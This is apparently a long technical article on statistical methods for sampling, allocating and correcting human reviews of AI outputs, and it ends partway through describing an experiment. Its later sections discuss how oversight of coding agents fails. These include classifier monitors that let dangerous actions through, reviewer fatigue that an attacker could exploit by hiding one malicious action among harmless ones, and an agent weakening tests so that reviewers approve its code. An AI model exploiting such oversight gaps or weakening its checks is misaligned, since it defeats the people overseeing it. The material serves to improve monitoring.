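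Uneven selection can improve precision if the monitor misses few errors. Suppose it flags 1,000 outputs that contain 270 of the 280 errors. With 150 random reviews of flagged outputs and 50 of the rest, the standard deviation of the estimated error total is about 54, less than half that of a simple random sample of the same size. Sampling unevenly to gain precision is called importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate how often language models give harmful answers. For most queries, weighted estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines importance sampling with stratification, dividing items into groups and sampling from each. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the combination has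 a lower squared error than either method alone.

### Why a bandit's averages run low

The calculation so far assumes that the company fixed its 160 and 40 reviews in advance. A bandit policy uses earlier results to choose what to review next, which biases even the average within a single stream. In the earlier calculation for greedy selection, D's estimated rate averaged 6.3% instead of 8%.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem needs two conditions:

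- **Exploit.** If a policy would choose an arm with a given record, it would also choose it with the same number of samples and a higher average.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** If the policy doesn't choose an arm, that arm's results don't affect which of the others it chooses.

Under these conditions, each arm's average is either correct or too low in expectation. It is too low whenever the arm's own results affect how often the policy samples that arm. Greedy selection, epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB meet the conditions, and Nie and colleagues extend the result to Thompson sampling.

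The smallest example has three reviews and two streams. The company reviews one output from C and one from D, then gives the third review to whichever stream has the higher observed error rate, with ties going to D. C gets a second review only if its first found an error and D's didn't. That second review usually finds nothing, which cuts C's observed rate from 100% to 50%. If C's first review finds nothing, C gets no second review that could raise its observed rate above 0%. The bias under Nie and colleagues' formula is −½ × 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.92, or −0.9 percentage points, so C's observed rate averages 1.1% instead of 2%.

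A targeted review programme therefore has two opposing biases, which cancel only by luck. Pooling all the reviews overstates the AI system's error rate, because most of them come from streams with high error rates. The average within each stream understates that stream's error rate.

The second bias can coexist with the winner's curse, the tendency of whatever looks best to have been overestimated, although the two seem contradictory. The stream at the top of this week's ranking is probably there partly by chance, so its observed rate is probably too high. But the top stream varies from one run to another, and any particular stream's observed rate, averaged over many runs, is too low.

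The bias is largest when there are few samples. In Nie and colleagues' simulations with normally distributed results and 8 to 40 samples in total, it was between 0.25 and 0.37 standard deviations. In long runs, it nearly disappeared under epsilon-greedy selection but persisted under greedy selection, which permanently stopped sampling some arms.

### Repairs

Nie and colleagues compared three ways to remove the bias. The table shows each method's squared error as a percentage of the plain average's squared error.

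| Repair | Bias remaining | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out samples | None | 101% to 135% |
| Weighting by selection probability (epsilon-greedy only) | None | 244% to 399% |
| Conditional likelihood | 2% to 18% | 40% to 99% |

With held-out samples, the analyst takes two samples each time, shows one to the policy and uses the other only for estimation. Conditional likelihood estimates the true averages as those that best explain the results, given the policy's choices. It had the lowest error, but the analyst has to know the exact selection rule and add random noise to its choices from the start. The method therefore can't be used on data that a company has already collected with an ordinary policy.

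Weighting removed the bias but made the estimates much less accurate. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows why with two identical arms. Each arm gets half the samples in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, each sample goes to the arm that looks better with 90% probability. Later results get a weight of 1.1 if their arm started well and 10 if it started badly, so an arm's estimate varies much more after a bad start. Across repeated experiments, the estimates mix these two cases and don't follow a bell curve, so the usual confidence intervals are unreliable.

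Under Thompson sampling, a stream might have a 15% chance of getting the next review. If the company has logged that probability, an error found there counts as 1/0.15, or about 6.7, errors. Plain UCB gives no usable probabilities because it picks one stream with certainty at each step.

Setting a minimum probability for each stream limits the weights. If the company lets Thompson sampling choose 80% of the time and picks a stream at random otherwise, every stream has at least a 5% chance and no weight exceeds 20. As calculated earlier, this much exploration can reduce the number of errors caught by up to 2.1 a week. Even with a minimum, confidence intervals may be unreliable, because the policy can settle by chance on either of two equally good arms. Hadad and colleagues therefore give less weight to results collected when an arm's probability was low, which introduces a small bias that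 vanishes as data accumulate. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses a similar approach for contextual bandits to estimate how much a new policy would improve on a fixed one. Neither method can help with a stream that the policy stopped choosing after ten reviews.

Predictions can reduce the variance as well. Let mᵢ be the monitor's estimate of the probability that output i is an error. The doubly robust estimator adds up the predictions for all outputs, then uses the reviews to correct them:

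T̂ = Σ mᵢ + Σ Zᵢ(Yᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it works if either the review probabilities or the monitor's predictions are right. If the company logged the probabilities and calculated each prediction before it saw the label, the estimate is unbiased however bad the monitor is. An error outside stream D that the monitor scored 0.6 now adds a correction of 0.4 × 187.5 = 75 instead of 187.5, but an error that it scored 0.01 still adds about 186. The estimator therefore helps least with the errors the monitor misses, which are usually the ones that make the overall rate hard to measure.

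### How large a random slice must be

The simplest solution is to reserve some reviews for outputs drawn at random from the whole week's traffic and estimate the overall rate from those alone. Every output has the same probability of selection, so the analyst needs no weights. The company can also use the labels for the policy and the monitor, because they don't affect which outputs are drawn for the next random sample. It does have to fix the sample size beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good would bias the estimate again.

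To estimate a rate p to within ±E at the 95% confidence level, the slice needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

reviews. For the company's true rate of 2.8%, that gives:

| Margin of error | Reviews needed | Time at 20 a week | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 260 | 3 months | 9 days |
| ±1 point | 1,050 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| ±0.5 points | 4,200 | 4 years | 5 months |
| ±0.28 points | 13,300 | 13 years | 15 months |

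Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. Twenty random reviews a week are therefore enough for an annual figure but too few to show whether last month's fix worked. To estimate the rate of a rare error to within ±50%, reviewers need to find about 15 errors, however low the rate is. If one output in 10,000 is an error, finding 15 takes about 150,000 random reviews, or 15 years of the company's entire review budget.

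### The tax-audit study

For decades, tax authorities have had to both find errors and measure them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs targeted audits to collect unpaid tax and a separate programme of random research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It put the gap at $441 billion in 2019. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to test whether one selection policy could serve both purposes.

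The researchers used IRS research audits from 2006 to 2014, about 14,000 a year. Since the IRS had audited all of these returns closely, the researchers could treat them as a complete population and reveal a result only when a policy selected that return. Each policy selected 600 returns a year from a random 80% of that year's audits, or about 11,300. Results became available a year late, so selection was random for the first two years. Each policy used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the reward, which was the extra tax found, from 500 entries on the return. Each policy was also used to estimate the average underpayment across all returns, including those it hadn't selected. The researchers repeated the exercise 20 times.

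Greedy selection, UCB and epsilon-greedy estimated the average from the model's predictions for every return. The researchers' own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS), used Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Each year it worked as follows:

1. Predict the extra tax for every return and select the highest predictions outright. In the two settings reported below, these made up 80% of the budget, or 480 returns.
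2. Pass the remaining predictions through an increasing function, such as e^(αr), where r is the rescaled prediction. A small α makes the results nearly equal, so selection is almost random. A large α favours the highest predictions.
3. Group returns with similar values into bins.
4. Give each bin a probability proportional to its average value, with a minimum of 2.5% or 5%.
5. Make the last 120 selections by drawing a bin at random, then a return at random within it.

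If a bin has probability πₕ and contains Nₕ returns, each return in it has a selection probability of 120πₕ/Nₕ. The estimate counts each of the 480 certain selections once and divides each of the other results by its selection probability. The bin probabilities stay fixed for the year because updating them after each draw would make the selection probabilities very hard to calculate. When the researchers tried to estimate such probabilities for Thompson sampling by simulation on a different dataset, about 75% of the probabilities came out as zero, even with 1,000 simulated runs for each step.

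The table gives bias, standard deviation and total error as percentages of the true average underpayment. Total error combines the other two.

| Policy | Extra tax found | Bias | Standard deviation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| UCB | $42.4M | 15.3% | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| ABS, first setting | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 34.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
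| The same, estimated from the random 10% only | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| ABS, second setting | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 26.8% |
| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 13.1% |

(Random selection's total error should not be lower than its standard deviation, and the paper doesn't explain why it is.)

ABS found more than three times as much tax as random selection and was almost free of bias. Every policy except random selection had overlapping confidence intervals for the amount of tax found, so the $2.1 million by which greedy beat the first ABS setting could be due to chance. Overlapping intervals don't show that the policies are equally good. All of them ran on the same 20 datasets, so comparing them dataset by dataset would have been a sharper test. ABS also had an advantage in tuning, because the researchers' grid allowed up to 480 combinations of settings for ABS and only eight each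 for UCB and epsilon-greedy.

Although the ABS estimate had low bias, it was further from the truth than greedy's in a typical year because so much of it rested on 120 random audits. Epsilon-greedy's model-based estimate was the most accurate in the table. Averaging over several years shrinks random errors but leaves bias in place. If the bias stayed constant and the random errors were independent from year to year, the first ABS setting's average would become more accurate than greedy's after about four years, and more accurate than epsilon-greedy's after about 25.

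Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nobody can guarantee how biased they are. The researchers could calculate the 6.1% only because they had the true answer, which a tax authority wouldn't have. US government guidance from 2018 also called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments, with a margin of ±3% or better. Henderson and colleagues calculate that meeting this standard would take about 975 random audits in their setting, which matches the standard formula for a yes-or-no share near 50%. An average in dollars is much harder to estimate, because a few returns with very large underpayments can dominate it.

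UCB did no better than greedy, although it selected people with higher incomes. Its bonus depended on how widely the decision trees' predictions for a return varied. They varied most for high earners, who were fewer and whose underpayments differed more. More audits would reduce some of this spread, but not the part that reflected real variation in underpayments. The bonus included both parts, so UCB kept selecting high earners for audit without collecting more tax.

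The IRS has since adopted a split that is closer to a separate random slice. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes 4,000 research audits for tax year 2021. The IRS drew 1,500 at random within groups, so that every return had a chance of selection, and aimed the other 2,500 at returns where it expected large changes. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate less certain. The number of research audits of returns claiming a tax credit for low earners fell from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500, which would roughly double the margin of error for that group. The IRS had no plan for evaluating the new design when it dropped the old one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools, which it uses in selecting audits.

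### Applying the tax results to AI outputs

A company that estimates its error rate by averaging its monitor's scores over all outputs is using the same kind of model-based estimate that was off by 16% under greedy selection in the tax study. With 10% random selection, the bias was less than half as large.

The tax study also supports using targeted reviews for training, even though they are unsuitable for a simple average. The model found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less when it was trained only on randomly selected audits, which is how the IRS was training its own risk model at the time.

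ABS is less promising for a company with a small budget and rare errors. About half of the audited returns needed a correction of at least $200, but only 2.8% of the company's outputs are errors. Suppose the company used ABS with 160 certain selections and 40 random ones. If its lowest-scoring bin held 9,000 outputs and had the minimum probability of 5%, that bin would get two reviews a week on average. A single error found there would count as 4,500 errors and raise the estimated error rate by 45 percentage points.

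If the reward measures harm, UCB would probably have the same problem it had with high earners. The damage done by long agent sessions that touch payments or customer data may vary enormously, and a bonus based on that variation would send reviewers to those sessions even when there was nothing left to learn. Rewards that only count errors are less prone to this problem because yes-or-no labels vary little when errors are rare.

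Random reviews are less of a burden at an AI company than at a tax authority. A random tax audit burdens a person who has probably done little wrong. Of the random selections, 53% led to a change of less than $200, compared with 37% of the greedy selections. Reviewing a correct output mainly takes the reviewer's time. The company also gets its labels within days instead of a year. It could choose 40 of its 200 weekly reviews at random and know its overall error rate to within one percentage point after six months, without calculating any weights.

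## Dividing reviews between streams to measure each one

A random sample of all outputs measures the overall error rate but provides little information about any one stream. With forty random reviews a week, each of the company's four streams gets only about ten. A manager deciding whether stream C's coding agent can work with less supervision needs to know C's own error rate. The company can instead draw a separate random sample from each stream and choose each sample's size.

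### Neyman allocation

Suppose stream h has N_h of the N outputs, and its labels have standard deviation S_h. For yes-or-no labels with error rate p, S_h is √(p(1 − p)). With n_h random reviews in each stream, the variance of the estimated overall error rate is

Σ (N_h/N)² S_h² / n_h.

One more review in stream h reduces this by about (N_h/N)² S_h² / n_h². With 50 reviews in each stream, another review in D reduces the variance 37 times as much as another in A. The company should keep moving reviews to where they reduce the variance most until the reductions are equal, which happens when

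n_h ∝ N_h S_h.

This is Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. If a review in stream h takes c_h hours, the company equalises the reduction per hour of review across streams, which makes n_h proportional to N_h S_h / √c_h. Quadrupling the time per review in one stream therefore halves its number of reviews relative to the other streams.

The company's streams are the same size, so only the standard deviations matter. The table compares four ways to divide the 200 reviews, ignoring the small gain in precision from never drawing the same output twice.

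| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Errors found | Standard error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 1.15 points |
| Neyman | 16 | 36 | 50 | 98 | 9.2 | 0.98 points |
| Mostly D | 14 | 13 | 13 | 160 | 13.2 | 1.34 points |
| D only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 16 | No estimate |

Neyman allocation finds more errors than an even split and measures them more precisely. An even split would need 272 reviews to match its precision. Shifting reviews further from an even split than Neyman allocation does finds more errors but reduces precision. The water-filling rule, which gave the four streams 17, 37, 52 and 94 reviews, comes close to Neyman allocation because the square root in the rule is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result.

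Neyman allocation gives the same weight to an error of one percentage point in every stream. With 16 reviews, the standard error of A's rate is 1.1 points, more than five times the rate itself. If the company cares about relative accuracy, it can give each stream an importance weight w_h and make n_h proportional to √(w_h S_h² / c_h). Weighting each stream by 1/p² would put about 105 reviews in A and 16 in D, but A's standard error would still be more than twice A's rate.

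### Prediction-powered inference

The company can also use an AI reviewer's judgement on every output, even though that judgement is often wrong. Let fᵢ be the AI's verdict on output i, for example 1 for an error and 0 for fine. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates a stream's error rate as

average of f over all outputs + average of (Y − f) over the reviewed outputs.

Suppose the AI calls 12% of stream D's outputs errors. People review 100 of the stream's outputs, chosen at random, and find nine errors, while the AI called 13 of the same 100 errors. The AI overstated the error rate in the sample by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the stream is 12% − 4% = 8%. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians already knew this method as the difference estimator. The method is also the doubly robust estimator when every output in the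 stream is equally likely to be selected for review.

A poor AI reviewer can make this estimate less precise than the human labels alone. PPI++, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic introduced in 2023, therefore adds a tuning coefficient λ:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄_reviewed).

Ȳ is the error rate among the reviewed outputs, and the f̄ terms are the AI's average verdicts on all outputs and on the reviewed ones. Setting λ to 0 ignores the AI, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, use the coefficient that minimises the variance, restricted to between 0 and 1:

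λ* = Cov(Y, f) / Var(f).

The remaining variance, A_h = Var(Y − λ*f), is called rectification difficulty. If the AI has judged every output, or a very large sample of them, the variance of the stream's estimate is A_h/n_h. A stream with twice the remaining variance therefore needs twice as many human labels for the same precision.

Suppose the AI reviewer flags 12% of D's outputs as errors. Half of those flags are correct, and they catch 75% of D's errors. Human labels alone give a variance of 0.0736. Ordinary PPI gives 0.0784, which is worse than ignoring the AI. Setting λ to 0.48 lowers the variance to 0.0495, so the company needs a third fewer human labels in D for the same precision.

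The same AI reviewer would reduce the labels needed in stream A by only 1.5% if it caught 75% of A's errors and flagged fine outputs as often as in D, because almost all its flags would be false. Neyman allocation based on residual variance gives the four streams 18, 39, 53 and 90 reviews. With this allocation, the standard error is 0.87 points, so the company could match the precision of human labels alone with about 21% fewer reviews.

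*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) applies the same idea to individual items. The ideal probability of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of its contribution to the variance. If the monitor's scores are accurate, an output scored 0.5 should be about five times as likely to be reviewed as one scored 0.01.

### Learning where labels are needed

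All these allocations depend on variances that the company doesn't know. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) predicts them from automatic scores, without pilot labels, by adding the uncertainty about each item to the spread of scores between items. For yes-or-no labels, the total is s̄(1 − s̄), where s̄ is the group's average score. But if the monitor misses most of a stream's errors, this method gives that stream too few reviews.

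TRD-UCB, the policy that Ye and colleagues propose, learns the variances from the labels as they arrive:

1. Review a few random outputs in every stream, at least two, and record the AI's verdict on each.
2. For each stream, fit λ and calculate the residual variance Â.
3. Add a margin ρ for uncertainty, which shrinks as the stream gets more labels and grows slowly with the total number of labels.
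4. Give each stream the index w(√Â + ρ)² / (c n²), and review a random output from the stream with the highest index.
5. Refit λ and Â for that stream, and repeat until the remaining budget can't cover the most expensive label.
6. Report the PPI++ estimate for each stream.

When UCB is used to find errors, it concentrates reviews on the stream with the highest error rate. TRD-UCB divides by n², where n is the number of reviews a stream has received, so a stream's index falls quickly as it is reviewed and every stream keeps a share of the budget.

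Ye and colleagues measure regret as the extra weighted variance over an oracle given every residual variance. They prove that regret is at most of order ln B / B² for a budget of B. The oracle's own variance shrinks like 1/B, so the relative loss from having to learn the residual variances is at most of order ln B / B. The loss is small because TRD-UCB's sample sizes differ from the ideal ones by at most order √(B ln B), and near the best allocation the extra variance depends on the square of that difference.

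The proof requires bounded labels and some residual variance in every stream, so it excludes streams with no errors. It covers the version with the full margin ρ, but the researchers tested a version with a different, scaled-down bonus.

### A synthetic test and a real survey

The synthetic test had 100 survey questions, which correspond to streams, and 2,000 labels. Ye and colleagues repeated it 500 times. The table shows how much each policy's expected error exceeded the oracle's. All four policies used the same PPI++ estimator.

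| Policy | Excess over the oracle |
|---|---|
| TRD-UCB | 3.4% |
| Thompson sampling | 6.9% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 9.0% |
| Uniform | 36.4% |

Thompson sampling here draws a plausible residual variance for each question, rather than an error rate. It adapts *TS-Neyman* (2026), which uses such draws to learn the variances of human labels. TRD-UCB matched the actual error of uniform allocation's estimates with 18% to 23% fewer labels when uniform allocation used 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

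The real data came from 68 multiple-choice questions in a survey, and GPT-4.1-mini predicted each respondent's answers. Each question had between 651 and 2,058 respondents, and the researchers repeatedly resampled their answers. The next table shows how much the actual squared error of each policy's estimates exceeded the oracle's.

| Labels | TRD-UCB | Thompson sampling | Uniform | Uniform, human labels only |
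|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| 2,000 | 7.3% | 11.2% | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| 3,000 | 5.2% | 7.9% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| 4,000 | 3.8% | 5.1% | 8.9% | 12.0% |

Uniform allocation was more accurate than TRD-UCB below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question. From 2,000 labels on, TRD-UCB needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels than uniform allocation.

The saving was smaller partly because there was less to gain. The survey questions differed less in difficulty, so even the oracle's expected error was only about 10% lower than uniform allocation's. The AI's usefulness also varied little between questions. On 21 of the 68, it gave the same prediction for every respondent, so its answers could not help at all.

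The other reason matters more for AI review. On the survey's 25 yes-or-no questions, the variance estimate depends on the average answer. If early answers happen to be nearly all "no", the estimated variance falls, and TRD-UCB collects few more labels even though its estimate is still wrong. The synthetic results followed a bell curve, where a sample's average is independent of its spread, so this problem hardly arose.

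The company's even split gives 36% more variance than Neyman allocation, similar to uniform allocation in the synthetic test. But the company's labels are yes-or-no and far more lopsided than most survey answers. After three reviews of stream D, there is a 78% chance that reviewers have found no errors, which makes the estimated variance zero. Ye and colleagues found that a larger exploration bonus, or pulling the variance estimates towards a common value, reduces this problem.

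Allocation matters more when the streams also differ in importance and cost. In scenarios constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty varied together, TRD-UCB's error was up to 40% lower than uniform allocation's.

### When the company has no useful streams

*Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning* (Morimoto, Goldin and Ho, 2025) presents PartiBandits, a policy that creates its own groups. It uses half the labels to train a classifier and groups items by the classifier's predictions. It uses the other half to measure those groups. It divides a fixed share of this second half evenly among the groups and gives the rest to whichever group has the highest upper bound on its standard deviation divided by its number of labels. This ranks groups the same way as TRD-UCB, apart from differences in weights and margins.

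With N labels, the squared error of simple random sampling is of order Var(Y)/N. Ignoring logarithmic factors, PartiBandits achieves

(ν + e^(−cN/log N)) / N,

where ν is the lowest squared error that any available classifier could reach and c is a positive constant. The saving is large if features predict the labels almost perfectly, because ν is then close to zero.

The advantage can disappear when errors are rare. If no recognisable kind of output is wrong more than half the time, the best ordinary classifier labels every output as correct. All outputs then fall into a single group, and ν equals the base rate of 2.8%, slightly more than the variance of 2.7%. Morimoto and colleagues suggest penalising missed errors more heavily, so that the classifier separates riskier outputs from safer ones even if most outputs in both groups are correct.

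In a test on health records, PartiBandits estimated the share of patients who were Black and had hypertension. It did better than simple random sampling with larger budgets, but worse with small ones. The test included only patients whose postcodes gave an especially high or low probability of being Black, which made the features more informative than usual.

In a separate simulation, plain Thompson sampling stopped improving its estimate of the average as labels accumulated, because it prioritized the groups with the highest rates and collected few labels elsewhere. This is consistent with Thompson sampling's better performance in the survey, where it prioritized the questions with the most remaining uncertainty.

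### Full labels or quick comparisons

A company may also be able to ask reviewers for a quicker kind of judgement. Suppose two AI reviewers rate the severity of an agent's mistake at 3 and 8 out of 10. A person could spend 20 minutes working out the right rating, or two minutes deciding which of the two is closer.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents PCAL, a method for dividing a budget between full labels and comparisons. PCAL uses an initial fully labelled sample to choose each item's probability of getting a full label, a comparison or neither. It picks the probabilities that minimise the variance of the final estimate, then uses them to decide at random what each item gets.

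They prove that comparisons can't replace full labels entirely. If full labels contain information that comparisons lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of full labels approaches zero. When the probabilities are the same for every item, the best budget includes some comparisons if

ρ > (e₁ − e₃) / (e₂ − e₃).

Here ρ is the cost of a full label divided by the cost of a comparison. The e's measure how much information relevant to the estimate is available with a full label, with a comparison, and with the AI ratings alone. If a full label costs ten times as much as a comparison but adds only six times as much information, the company should buy some comparisons.

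Asking a human which of two AI reviewers' estimates is closer to the truth is of little use for yes-or-no errors. If the reviewers give an output different probabilities of being an error, the higher one is closer exactly when the output is an error, so deciding which is closer takes the same work as labelling the output. Comparisons are more promising for severity ratings.

In a test on 5,512 online requests with human politeness ratings, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only full labels. But Dong and colleagues assumed the prices and calculated the comparisons from the human ratings, so the comparisons contained no additional errors. The company would also need five weeks to collect the starting sample of 1,000 full labels.

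### Random draws and valid intervals

Reviewers must draw outputs at random within each stream, or know and correct for the selection probabilities, because PPI assumes that the AI's mistakes on reviewed outputs are typical of its mistakes on the rest. Suppose people review only the outputs in D that the AI flags, and half are errors. The AI then overstates the error rate in that sample by 50 points. Ordinary PPI subtracts those 50 points from the 12% of D that the AI flags, and estimates D's error rate as −38%. Inverse-probability weighting can't fix this, because the unflagged outputs had no chance of review.

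The AI reviewer also mustn't learn from the same labels that correct it, because it would then look more accurate on reviewed outputs than on others. Engineers who want to use the labels for both purposes can split them into parts and use each part to correct a model trained on the others.

Confidence intervals are harder to justify when earlier labels determine the sample sizes. In the survey test, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92.4% to 94.8% of the time, but Ye and colleagues say a full justification is still missing. Rare errors are also a problem, because 16 reviews of stream A find no errors 97% of the time, and the usual formula then gives an interval of zero width. An exact calculation shows that 16 clean reviews rule out only error rates above about 17%.

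Each Monday, the company can use past weeks' labels to set that week's sample sizes, then estimate the week's error rates from that week's labels alone. This avoids the adaptive part of the problem because the sample sizes no longer depend on the labels in the estimate, but the allocation lags by a week.

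## Reviewers who tire, disagree and make mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors and mark some good outputs as errors. Suppose the company's reviewers catch 90% of errors and clear 98% of good outputs, and they read 1,000 outputs from stream B, where 1% are errors. They catch nine of the ten errors, but they also mark about 20 of the 990 good outputs. In total they mark about 29 outputs, or 2.9%, which is almost three times the true error rate, and only 31% of those marks are right.

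A company that knows how accurate its reviewers are can correct the observed rate. Let p be the true error rate, q the share of outputs that reviewers mark, a the share of errors they catch, and b the share of good outputs they clear. Then q = ap + (1 − b)(1 − p), which gives

p = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

For stream B, that is 0.0088/0.88, or 1%. Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease rates from imperfect tests.

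The correction removes the bias but leaves the estimate noisy. Estimating B's error rate this way takes over three and a half times as many reviews as it would with perfect reviewers, and with 200 reviews the corrected estimate falls below zero about one time in six. The corrected estimate also depends heavily on b. If the company believes its reviewers clear 99% of good outputs when they actually clear 98%, the corrected rate comes out at 2.1%, twice the true rate. Measuring b to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 reviews of outputs already known to be good.

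### How wrong labels mislead a bandit

With these reviewers, a bandit policy that counts every mark as an error would see the following rates.

| Stream | True error rate | Share of outputs marked | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 2.2% | 8% |
| B | 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| C | 2% | 3.8% | 48% |
| D | 8% | 9.0% | 80% |

The order of the streams is still right because the reviewers are equally accurate on every stream. But D now looks only about four times as bad as A, although it is actually 40 times as bad, so the policy takes longer to tell the streams apart.

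The ranking of streams can change if reviewers' accuracy varies between them. Suppose stream A is legal summaries, and reviewers wrongly mark 10% of the good ones as errors. They then mark 10.2% of A, compared with 9.0% of D. The policy moves its reviews to A and catches about one real error every three weeks, instead of 14 a week in D. More reviews don't correct the ranking, because they reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance, which is the kind UCB and Thompson sampling account for.

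Missed errors, by contrast, can make a stream look safer than it is. If D's errors are well hidden and reviewers catch only 10% of them, they mark 2.6% of D's outputs as wrong and 3.8% of C's. A policy that prefers C would still catch more errors, since 200 reviews would catch 3.6 in C and only 1.6 in D, but a manager would be badly wrong to conclude that D was safer.

### When to review an output twice

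A second review of an output that the first reviewer cleared is usually a poor use of time. A cleared output from stream D still has a 0.9% chance of being an error, which is higher than the 0.2% for an unread output in A but slightly lower than the 1% in B. However, if reviewers catch only half of all errors, a cleared output from D has a 4.2% chance of being wrong, and rereading it is worth more than a first review in C.

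Outputs that a reviewer has marked are different, because the company is about to act on them. Let g be the probability that a marked output really is an error, h the harm of leaving an error in place, and w the cost of acting on a good output, such as reverting a sound code change. If the company would otherwise act on the mark, a second, independent review is worth

(1 − g)bw − g(1 − a)h,

or zero if that is negative. The first term is the saving from rescuing good outputs, and the second is the harm from errors that the second reviewer wrongly clears.

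If h is £500 and w is £100, checking a marked output from stream B is worth about £52. A first review of an unread output is worth about £2.50 in B and £34 in D, so checking the marked output from B should take priority. Checking a marked output from D is worth nothing, because most marks in D are right and the company would do better to act on the mark even if the second reviewer disagreed.

Second reviews also improve measurement. Suppose the company counts an output from B as an error only when two reviewers independently mark it. Only marked outputs need a second review, so the company does just 3% more reviews, and the variance of the corrected error rate falls by almost two thirds. The rule would also fix the bandit's ranking in the legal summaries example, since two reviewers would both mark 1.2% of A and 6.5% of D.

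Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic version of this. A fast classifier flags risky actions by a coding agent, and a slower one rechecks only those. The recheck cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on a separate set of 52 real ones.

All these figures for pairs of reviewers assume that they make mistakes independently, but people who take the same shortcuts make some of the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. If the agent has weakened a test, two reviewers who rely on it will both approve the change.

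### Fatigue and the safest escalation rate

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens when an automatic filter, called a guard, escalates too many of an agent's actions to one person for approval. The guard, which is partly a language model, gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The data are 125 coding-agent actions, most chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

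Turan first checked whether each action had a single right label. Three copies of a language model, told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, labelled the same actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less. But if people differ in how much risk they accept, extra reviews won't settle which label is right, and the company has to choose a standard.

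To model fatigue, Turan assumes that a reviewer who has already handled ℓ escalations catches a dangerous action with probability

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, she misses nothing in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and 80% from the 65th onwards. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that get past both the guard and the reviewer.

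| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse because each extra request tires the reviewer. Once she is past her capacity, one more routine request lowers her chance of catching each later dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, that request makes her miss 0.2 more of them on average. With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything would be best under Turan's weights, which treat letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

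An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions to the reviewer lets the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until there have been about 100 harmless actions.

Turan presents all this as a consequence of the assumed formula, since no human reviewer took part. The rates of 64% to 72% apply only to this set, in which two thirds of the actions were dangerous. The result also depends on the reviewer taking requests in the order they arrive. If she could read the riskiest first, the extra requests would come last and could not tire her before she reached the dangerous ones. A company can sort its queue this way when it reviews finished work, but not when each agent is waiting for permission.

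### How closely people read approval requests

Anthropic has measured attention directly. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command, or it can use "auto mode", in which a classifier decides. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

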